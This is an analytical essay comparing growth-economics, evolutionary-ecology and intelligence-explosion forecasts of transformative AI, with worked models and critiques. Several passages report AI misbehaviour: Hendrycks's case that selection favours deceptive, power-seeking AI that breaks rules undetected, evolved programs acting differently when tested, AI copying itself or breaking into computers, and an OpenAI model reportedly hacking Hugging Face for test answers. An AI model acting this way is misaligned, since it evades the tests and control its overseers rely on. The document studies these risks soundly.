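If AI took over 90% of tasks within ten years and σ were 0.3, growth over the decade would average about 10% a year if no displaced workers switched to the remaining tasks and 39% if they all did. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Few programmers could switch to either within a month, though many could within several years, so growth would probably fall between the two columns and move towards the second over time. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than their others because it assumes practically unlimited AI labour. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run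 at most 100 million simulated workers.

### How long the bottlenecks might last

Jones and Tonetti used American data to estimate how quickly automation removes bottlenecks. In their account, people improve slowly at a given task while machines improve quickly, and automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". Their main estimate is that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did, but that minimum drops to 0.1 if automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported.

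They then simulated the future with a loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas bring more automation. If machines go on improving as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast simulation starts from growth of 4.2% in 2020, about double the slow one's rate, so its early dates are probably too soon even for an economy whose growth is about to accelerate sharply.

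Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which combines the returns to research with the effects of automation. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at

population growth × Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

The slow simulation sets Φ at 0.95 and population growth at 1%, which implies economic growth of 19% a year in the very long run. With Φ at 0.90 the long-run rate would be 9%, and with Φ at 1 growth would have no upper limit. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely. The simulation's forecast for the next few decades is more robust than its long-run forecast, because when Φ is near 1 the economy approaches its final growth rate extremely slowly.

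Critics dispute both the model's forecasts and its structure. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario of the version of the model it discusses, mainly because its author expects automation earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas over all tasks, although companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no AI workers whose numbers grow with investment, which is the assumption behind Erdil and Besiroglu's growth explosion. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

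*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models separate kinds of research that help one another. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, output heads toward infinity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another route to runaway growth. Economic activity generates data, companies use the data to automate more tasks, and the extra output adds to both data and capital. Data and capital produce runaway growth together, but neither does alone. Because that model treats all tasks as alike, it cannot show whether a few tasks that are hard to automate would hold the economy back.

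Research has bottlenecks too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing rapidly (as summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026), but he expects large gains only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the remaining tasks.

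Such bottlenecks therefore delay explosive growth, and prevent it only if some essential tasks can never be automated. Much of the disagreement is about how fast machines improve. When Jones and Tonetti assume that every machine improves at the computer industry's rate, their own model also predicts explosive growth. Coey's objection goes further, because the model leaves out AI workers and changing its parameters wouldn't add them.

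Natural resources might limit growth even if machines did all the work. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income below 5%. If it stayed at 5% after machines had replaced labour, technology improving by 1% a year would support output growth of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20% a year. With a fixed workforce and capital's present one-third share of income, the same progress supports growth of 1.5% a year. The resource share could rise as resources became scarcer, which would eventually slow growth, but only after a long acceleration.

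Governments could also restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They cite England's attempt from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving, which smugglers defeated. But England was trying to keep the technology from foreigners while using it eagerly at home, so the case is weak evidence about governments that want to slow the use of AI in their own economies.

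After weighing these and other objections, Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at more than a third if AI robots could do any job more cheaply than people.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson reached a similar forecast from the historical pattern, without assuming anything about AI. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted two million years of world output with a few successive exponential curves, each faster than the last. The table shows his preferred version from the paper's 2000 revision. The first row tracks animal brain size because there was no economy to measure.

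| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of these three. Dividing 6.3 years by each gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He suggested that the jumps may occur because a faster way of growing becomes feasible only once the economy is large or dense enough.

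The narrow range is misleading. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Its actual doubling time was about 15 years, and Hanson inferred 6.3 by assuming that industry was still partway through a slow takeover of the economy. When he instead added four exponential curves together, which fitted the data almost as well, the next doubling time could be anything from two and a half weeks to four years.

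The predicted timing is even less reliable. Hanson's preferred version puts the next mode's arrival in 1976 or 1996 if industry lasts for as much growth as foraging or farming did, and both dates had passed when he published the revision. The other version gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if based on brain growth.

There are only three or four growth modes to learn from, with two or three jumps between them. Hanson had 54 estimates of world output, but more estimates from within the farming era would not add any jumps. The early figures are also very rough. His growth rate for foragers relies on genetic evidence of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million sometime between one million and 500,000 BCE. A contributor to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a forum discussion of such models, doubted that elaborate statistics on data this bad reveal more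 than a verbal argument would. In 2008 Hanson put the chance of the pattern failing at a quarter to a half, which looks low for such a short series.

### What growth economics predicts and what it leaves out

The models' clearest observable predictions concern growth and the division of income. Jones and Tonetti's simulations have three possible endings:

| Tasks that still need people | Growth of income per person | Capital's share of income |
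|---|---|---|
| None, after some date | Explodes | Rises to 100% |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | Accelerates, and may explode | Stays near 36% |
| A fixed few, for ever | Rises, then falls to about 0.5% a year | Falls to zero |

Capital's share falls in the last case because automated work becomes so cheap that nearly all spending goes on the tasks people still do. Anyone watching the economy should therefore track who earns the income as well as how fast the economy grows. It may take a very long time to tell the three cases apart from growth alone, since in the slow simulation growth follows almost the same path in all of them for 75 years.

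Economists have looked for early signs of a growth explosion, such as a rapidly rising share of computers in total capital, and have not found them. Trammell and Korinek warn that an explosion starting in research would give little warning in economic statistics. Ten more years of ordinary growth would count against the view that machines are about to replace workers throughout production, but much less against the view that an explosion will begin in research.

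Hanson's argument suggests another sign, which is that a new mode should already be growing at its own fast rate on a small scale before it changes the total. He noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The best candidate now may be computing power for AI. Trammell and Korinek report that the stock of computing power on Nvidia's chips doubled about every ten months over six years, much faster than the economy but far slower than Hanson's two-week doubling time. Hanson also cautioned that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them.

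Growth models usually take the date at which AI can do a given task from outside the model. Davidson used surveys and estimates of the brain's computing power, and Jones and Tonetti used past automation. Integrated models are designed to generate these dates themselves. In Epoch AI's GATE, investment buys computing power, computing power and better algorithms determine which tasks AI can do, and automation raises the output that pays for more investment. Trammell and Korinek describe such models as partly speculative, since the results depend on how much computing it takes to automate work that no machine has yet done.

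Most of these models also count research effort in a single unit of efficiency, a practice that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises. In such a model, a thousand copies of a weak AI can count as equal to one AI that solves problems the weak one never could. The difference matters most when a task is a bottleneck, because extra copies do not help if none of them can do the task.

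Output is also a poor guide to danger. Jones and Tonetti calculate that AI that was infinitely good at writing software and nothing else would raise American output by about 2%. But Jones points out that a criminal could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to break into the financial system, where damaging one essential link might do enormous harm.

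## What evolutionary ecology assumes and predicts

While growth economists treat AI as something people invest in and put to work, forecasters who reason from evolutionary ecology treat AI systems as a population. They assume that the systems differ from one another, spread at different rates and compete for computing power, energy and customers. They expect the systems that spread best to become the most common, whatever their designers intended.

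### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies to AI:

1. Variation: members of the population differ.
2. Retention: later members resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems plausibly already meet all three conditions. Companies offer many different models, base new ones on old ones and drop those nobody wants. Retention does not require exact copying, since even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier architectures and data. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* even simulates selection among units that never reproduce. But a forecaster learns little from the fact that AI meets these conditions, because they are so easy to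 meet. Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples, have met them for thirty years without becoming dangerous.

How fast selection changes a population depends partly on how long a generation lasts. Suppose 1% of AI systems have a trait that lets them leave 10% more copies per generation than the rest. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the trait reaches half the population after about 48 generations and 99% after about 96. If a generation lasts a year, reaching half takes nearly half a century. If it lasts a week, it takes about eleven months. Hendrycks imagines AI generations that last minutes, but their length can't be derived from the theory of selection.

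### When competitors coexist

One type does not always replace another. Ecologists' simplest model of competition, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, allows for both outcomes. Suppose that companies run by people (H) compete with companies run by AI (M):

growth rate of H = r × (1 − (H + a × M) ÷ 100)

growth rate of M = r × (1 − (M + a × H) ÷ 150)

The market could support 100 human-run companies or 150 AI-run ones if only one kind were present. The parameter a measures how much the two kinds depend on the same resources. At 0 they do not affect each other, and at 1 a company competes as strongly with the other kind as with its own. The table starts with 100 human-run companies and 10 AI-run ones, sets r at 50% a year and updates the numbers once a year.

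| Year | Human-run, a = 0.5 | AI-run, a = 0.5 | Human-run, a = 0.8 | AI-run, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 71 | 81 | 69 | 54 |
| 20 | 43 | 126 | 27 | 119 |
| 30 | 36 | 132 | 8 | 141 |
| Long run | 33 | 133 | 0 | 150 |

With an overlap of 0.5, a third of the human-run companies survive. With an overlap of 0.8, none do. The dividing line is 100 ÷ 150, or 0.67, because above it a full population of AI-run companies takes up all the room that human-run ones need. Changing r alters how long this takes but not who survives. (If the overlap were above 1.5, the AI-run companies could not get started, and the incumbents would keep the market.)

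After ten years, the number of human-run companies is almost the same in both cases, so their decline is weak evidence of whether they will survive. AI-run companies even grow faster at first in the case that ends in coexistence, because they face less competition.

The dividing line also moves as AI improves. If the market could support 1,000 AI-run companies, human-run ones would survive only with an overlap below 0.1. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, gives some reason to hope for a small overlap. Bacteria persisted after animals evolved, and machines do not need oxygen or food. But machines, like people, need energy and land.

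### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

Hendrycks argues that competition pushes companies to hand more decisions to AI, because it is cheaper than human labour and companies that refuse lose business. Some give their systems looser rules than others. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of one told never to break it, plus others, so he expects it to do better and its owners to copy it. He expects deception and power-seeking to spread in the same way. Once AI systems design their successors, people have less influence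 over the next generation. A few careful developers would not prevent this, because less careful ones would outcompete them. In nature, altruism evolves mainly between relatives or between animals that can return favours, and Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI that no longer needs them.

The example of the looser rule leaves out how others respond. Customers may avoid a system that breaks the law when it can, and courts may punish its owner, so the extra options help only if violations often go undetected or penalties are small.

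Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also very broad. It often covers an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends it to AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI. Selection probably favours selfish AI in this sense, because useful products spread. But a spreadsheet that replaces a bookkeeper is also selfish in this sense, and it does not resist being switched off. A forecast that humans will lose control depends on a narrower kind of selfishness, which the argument supports less well.

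### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more cautious version in the journal PNAS in April 2026. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, is about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, systems spread in an open environment, and whatever helps them spread becomes more common.

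Müller and colleagues draw their main evidence for the ecosystem scenario from computer programs that copy themselves. In Tierra, an experiment from the early 1990s, such programs competed for memory and processor time. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) credits Tierra with showing that parasites can arise spontaneously. The parasites saved space by using their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own. Selfish behaviour therefore requires very little intelligence, and they point out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any. They conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human abilities.

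A more recent experiment combines the two scenarios. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, began with random 32-byte programs and gave those that evaluated a polynomial correctly more chances to interact with others. Programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve the problem. When the experiment penalized running, they more often evolved to stop early during the test but keep running and copy themselves outside it, so the test did not show what they would do elsewhere. Anyone who breeds AI by testing it could face the same problem, although AI developers, unlike Richards, normally decide what gets copied.

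For a population to move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario, it needs some way to reproduce without its breeders. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that the distinction is hard to use without measurable limits, and name five properties to check:

- The system can start new copies of itself.
- Changes to its memory, tools, code or instructions persist in later copies.
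- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging models or self-modification.
- Some variants do better than others, whether by earning money, attracting users or avoiding removal.
- The system can reach outside resources, such as cloud computing or robots.

Müller and colleagues give several reasons to expect the move. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so no single breeder is in charge. Cattle breeders select for milk, which does not help a cow escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. Imperfect control also favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Their announcement, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), therefore calls for complete control over AI reproduction.

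Müller and colleagues also suggest that evolving AI could be a new "major transition". Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced this term in 1995 for the few changes, such as the origin of DNA or of multicellular life, that reorganised how evolution works. Müller and colleagues cite AI's growing complexity, its new ways of processing information and its teams of agents as similar changes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) objects that such changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a transition. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes new ways of storing information from a new, higher-level unit of selection. AI has clearly brought new ways of storing information, but a team of agents would meet the second, stricter standard only if whole teams reproduced and competed as units.

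### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* accepts that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but denies that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and killed those that attacked people. In their view, whether selfishness evolves depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which members breed, and feral if it has escaped that control. Today's AI is domesticated by this standard, because companies decide which models to develop and release.

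In their view, Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. He shows that AI meets a minimal definition, which includes breeding, and then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. They add that AI development is also less Darwinian than biological evolution because engineers foresee some effects of a change, make large jumps and borrow ideas from unrelated products. They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it to kill, as some breeders have bred dogs to fight. They also agree that AI that reproduced without supervision could be gravely dangerous.

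Boudry applied this reasoning to *Evolvable AI* in a July 2026 letter to PNAS and, at greater length, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He argues that a market with many developers and users has many breeders, as medieval farming did, and that their different aims make it less likely that all AI will become selfish. Chess programs have been far better than any human for years and are no harder to control. Companies retrain models that deceive, so deception reduces a model's chances of spreading. If some AI did go feral, he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

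*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* replies that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years without knowing about genes. It adds that a model's future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone, so the model has no interest of its own to serve.

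### How far domestication protects

Suppose again that an unwanted trait lets AI systems leave 10% more copies, but that developers' tests now remove 20% of the systems with the trait in each generation. The ratio of these systems to the rest is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 each generation, so the trait dies out if it doesn't change, even though the tests miss most cases. But a variant that the tests never detect keeps its full 10% advantage. If it starts at 1% of the population, it reaches half in 48 generations, as it would without tests. To predict the outcome, both sides therefore need to establish whether developers will improve their tests faster than such variants spread.

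This is a problem for Boudry. If companies retrain models they catch deceiving, a model's future does depend on whether its deception succeeds. His example of chess programs is also weak, because a chess program cannot influence who copies it. A dog breeder, too, could usually tell when a dog had bitten someone.

Boudry's comparison with parasites is also less reassuring than it looks. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but parasites need their hosts to survive, whereas in the model of human-run and AI-run companies, the winner loses nothing when its competitor disappears. Boudry accepts that humans drove many large animals to extinction but calls this an exception, because feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people. That defence works only if the domesticated systems remain loyal and roughly as capable as the feral ones.

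Müller and colleagues have not shown that the ecosystem scenario is close either. A system that copies itself in an experiment meets only one of Rana and Singh's five conditions, and Müller and colleagues say that this copying did not result from evolution. They describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites AI agents and keeps promising versions, as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry points out that it is still a breeding programme, because its human designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have descendants.

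AI can also escape control without evolving to do so. *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post, describes an OpenAI model that got past the company's security and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. This behaviour did not come from a long contest among replicators. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the domestication argument does not address such cases, so even if it completely refuted Hendrycks, it would remove only one reason to worry.

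### AI architectures as an evolving population

Most of this debate relies on analogies, but *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) tries to measure how closely changes to AI systems resemble biological mutations. Spiro collected 935 experiments from 161 publications in which researchers removed or changed part of an AI system and recorded the effect on performance. He treats each change as a mutation. Among 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68% made performance worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. The distribution of effects has a similar shape to that of mutations in fruit flies and yeast, but only 1 to 6% of mutations are beneficial in the organisms he compares. Spiro attributes the higher figure for AI to engineers' foresight.

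That explanation is doubtful. Researchers often remove a component to show that it was useful, so the result does not measure how often their new ideas succeed. The 13% also depends on who collected the data. None of the 140 experiments Spiro gathered by hand improved performance, while 15.3% of the other 795, which a language model extracted, did. Spiro explains the difference by noting that the hand-gathered set contained only removals, but the 13% comes from removals too. If the 13% covers all 140, about 17% of the other 428 removals improved performance.

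The comparison with biology is also limited because Spiro had to reconstruct the biological samples from published summaries. He acknowledges that mutations in ordinary software have a similar pattern of effects, so the match may show only that AI systems, like organisms and other software, consist of many parts that depend on one another.

Spiro also counted 125 named architectures introduced between 2012 and 2024. The total fits an S-shaped curve that levels off at about 142, which implies that researchers will introduce only about 17 more, fewer than the 19 they introduced in 2021. Later counts can test this forecast, but they will not settle the dispute about selfishness, because people chose all of these architectures.

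### What the framework predicts

Evolutionary ecology makes different predictions depending on who controls reproduction:

| Question | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Which traits spread? | Those that developers and customers notice and reward | Those that help a system copy itself, gain resources and avoid removal |
| Which actors persist? | Companies whose AI satisfies buyers and regulators | Systems that can pay for or steal computing power |
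| How many kinds coexist? | About as many as people have distinct uses for | About as many as there are distinct ways to obtain resources |
| What would be an early sign? | Unwanted behaviour becomes rarer as tests improve | Systems survive repeated attempts to remove them, and their copies change |

Growth models do not answer most of these questions. In the long run, the two cases of the competition model support 167 and 150 companies in total, so an economist who measured only the total would see little difference between human-run companies surviving and disappearing. Ecologists usually take the total amount of resources as given, whereas growth economists try to explain it.

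Evolutionary ecology differs more sharply from intelligence-centred models, which often predict that one system will pull far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky, for example, cites the origin of life as a precedent. Hendrycks expects many AI systems to improve gradually and specialise. If several developers' systems stay close in ability for years, that favours his view. Competition within a population matters much less if one system suddenly pulls far ahead. The two frameworks also disagree about whether people can lose control of AI before it becomes more intelligent than they are.

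Forecasts from evolutionary ecology rarely include dates, which makes them hard to average with forecasts that do. Müller and colleagues urge restraint in speculating about timing. *The Next Ecology* predicts AI models that copy themselves by the end of 2027, but it bases this date on when a capable model with public weights will be cheap enough to pay for its own computing. Selection is part of the forecast only after copying begins.

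## What intelligence-centred models assume and predict

Intelligence-centred forecasters expect the largest changes to come after AI becomes more intelligent than people, because more intelligent AI would be better at improving AI. Economists and ecologists can both forecast large changes from AI that never reaches that point.

### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's version

I. J. Good thought that a machine better than people at all intellectual work, including the design of machines, would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. His conclusion needs another premise about how large each improvement is. Suppose the first such machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, the successor designs one that is 5% more capable, and each later gain is half the one before. Capability then levels off about 21% above that of the first machine, even though every machine improves on its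 designer.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the size of the improvements the central question. He called it the return on cognitive reinvestment: how much extra thinking power an AI gains by spending its thinking power on better hardware and algorithms. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. He described three possibilities for AI:

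- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each improvement takes exponentially more work than the last. If 1,000 units of work yield a gain equal to their natural logarithm, 6.908, then reinvesting that gain for ever raises the total only to 6.915.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually takes over research from people, and the whole economy speeds up together. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
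- **Explosion (k well above 1).** One AI improves itself quickly, using software and computers that already exist, and leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion because he saw history as a series of processes that search for better designs. Natural selection slowly produced the human brain. People then invented farming, science and computers, and each invention helped with later ones, but nobody could use them to enlarge their brain or speed up its neurons. An AI could make similar changes to itself, so he expected it to grow much faster than anything in human history.

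Yudkowsky's evidence that the returns are high comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to evolve. He admitted that this version of the argument is greatly oversimplified. Even a careful version would show only how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, which may have little to do with how hard it is for an AI to improve software. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns, so that past observations could rule out some of the curves.

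### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Yudkowsky's side has assumed the growth an intelligence explosion requires. That growth must keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but rapid growth often stops much sooner. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated world population to infinity in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad considers sustained acceleration so unusual that its advocates need very strong evidence, which he thinks they have not produced.

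He also argues that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry did more and more research. The productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18.

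The chip example supports Thorstad less than it seems to. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort had to grow only 18-fold, or about four doublings. That ratio is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's upper estimate of 5 for the returns to semiconductor research. If better chips had themselves supplied the research effort, they would have supplied far more than the next improvement required. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows fast enough.

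Thorstad's demand for evidence is still reasonable, since high returns in the past don't guarantee high returns through many more doublings. But falling research productivity doesn't settle the question without a comparison to the growth in research effort.

### The software feedback loop

Newer models make that comparison for AI software. Software efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

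Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips:

1. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research happens twice as fast.
2. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, because ideas get harder to find.
3. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long.

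At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 6 months, all the doublings together take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 55 months, at which point efficiency becomes infinite. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Length at r = 1.2 | Complete by | Length at r = 0.7 | Complete by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | month 6 | 6.0 months | month 6 |
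| 2nd | 5.3 | month 11 | 8.1 | month 14 |
| 5th | 3.8 | month 24 | 20 | month 59 |
| 10th | 2.1 | month 38 | 87 | month 321 |
| 20th | 0.7 | month 50 | 1,696 | month 6,581 |

The cases are three months apart after two doublings, but more than 23 years apart after ten, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The result is most sensitive to r when r is close to 1. At r = 1.05, the limit comes after about 15 years instead of four and a half, and at r = 1, efficiency keeps doubling every six months.

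(This r is not the exponent in dA/dt = k × A^r, the equation behind the straight line, exponential and hyperbola. In that equation, the two cases have exponents of 2 − 1/r, or 1.17 and 0.57.)

### Generation time

The calculation assumes that better software speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a new AI before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period. Each generation's improvement, however large, is finite, so capability cannot become infinite by any date.

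Suppose that in the r = 1.2 case each generation doubles software efficiency but takes at least three months. The first six doublings take about 27 months, as before. After that, each doubling takes three months. By month 55, efficiency has risen by a factor of about 33,000, whereas in the original calculation it reached infinity.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Many economic models treat any such acceleration as leading to infinity in a finite time, because their equation allows nothing between that and exponential growth. Ord shows that the in-between case becomes normal when generations take time.

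Ord expects progress to accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, then to continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally to level off. In a very short loop, an AI might take seconds to improve the software tools around it, but this affects only a small part of AI research, and the possible improvements would soon run out. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, by contrast, could take decades.

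Ord's result makes infinite progress less likely, but few forecasters expected that anyway. A 33,000-fold gain in under five years would still be dramatic, and Ord notes that even doing research ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year. The result is more useful to forecasters of transformative AI for showing that the shortest possible training run matters as much as r. Delays mattered in the same way in Chicago's reactor, where k was only 1.0006 and output doubled every two minutes because some neutrons emerged late. With the same k but no delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

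Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited range can prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out, because returns can change later. He recommends that AI companies report their generation times.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

AI does not yet do all AI research, so Cunningham and his eight co-authors ask whether the partial loop can already sustain an acceleration with no growth in human researchers or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links:

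- Doubling research effort doubles software efficiency about once, so r is about 1. Their estimates are that both have been tripling every year.
- Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- Each extra point raises research effort by some unknown percentage.

To keep the loop going, the 4.5 points have to double research effort again, which takes a gain of roughly 15% per point.

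Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026. Research had shown no clear benefit to engineers at the start of that period, and by April 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even if that is right, productivity rose only 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold increase over those 16 points. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, and making engineers more productive does not speed up the experiments they run.

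The conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving, and published estimates for leading models range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table shows the same calculation for four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research effort still assumed to triple each year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| × 2.5 | 0.8 | 18% |
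| × 3 | 1.0 | 15% |
| × 3.5 | 1.1 | 13% |
| × 10 | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the same 9% is enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold by 2026, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is probably rising, since each recent generation of models has helped researchers more than the last. Their calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining in mid-2026, and weaker evidence about 2027. Two of them call the calibration very loose in a summary for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

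Experiments may be the most serious bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of its products. Adding more AI researchers might only make them wait longer for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing power, using ten years of data from four AI companies. They modelled experiments in two ways, and the results were inconclusive.

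The threshold for r could change severalfold depending on how much research relies on computing power for experiments. Suppose labour contributes 35% of research effort and computing power the rest, so that doubling labour alone multiplies research by 2^0.35, or about 1.27. With a fixed number of chips, software efficiency would explode only if r were above 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9. The threshold would be lower if better software also reduced the computing power each experiment needs.

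An acceleration might also affect only some kinds of software, with the rest becoming a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They think AI will first accelerate in areas where answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while progress on less clear-cut work remains slow.

### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group whose 2026 predictions appeared at the start, combines many of these ideas. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes it in three stages:

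1. AI takes over programming at a leading AI company. The stage ends with an "automated coder", for which the company would sooner give up its human programmers than stop using AI to program.
2. AI improves at research taste, which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when its taste matches that of the best human researcher.
3. AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

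The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. More effective compute makes AI better at programming and research, which raises software efficiency further. In the third stage, progress accelerates without extra chips if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This is the same test as whether r is above 1, except that better research taste takes the place of more researchers.

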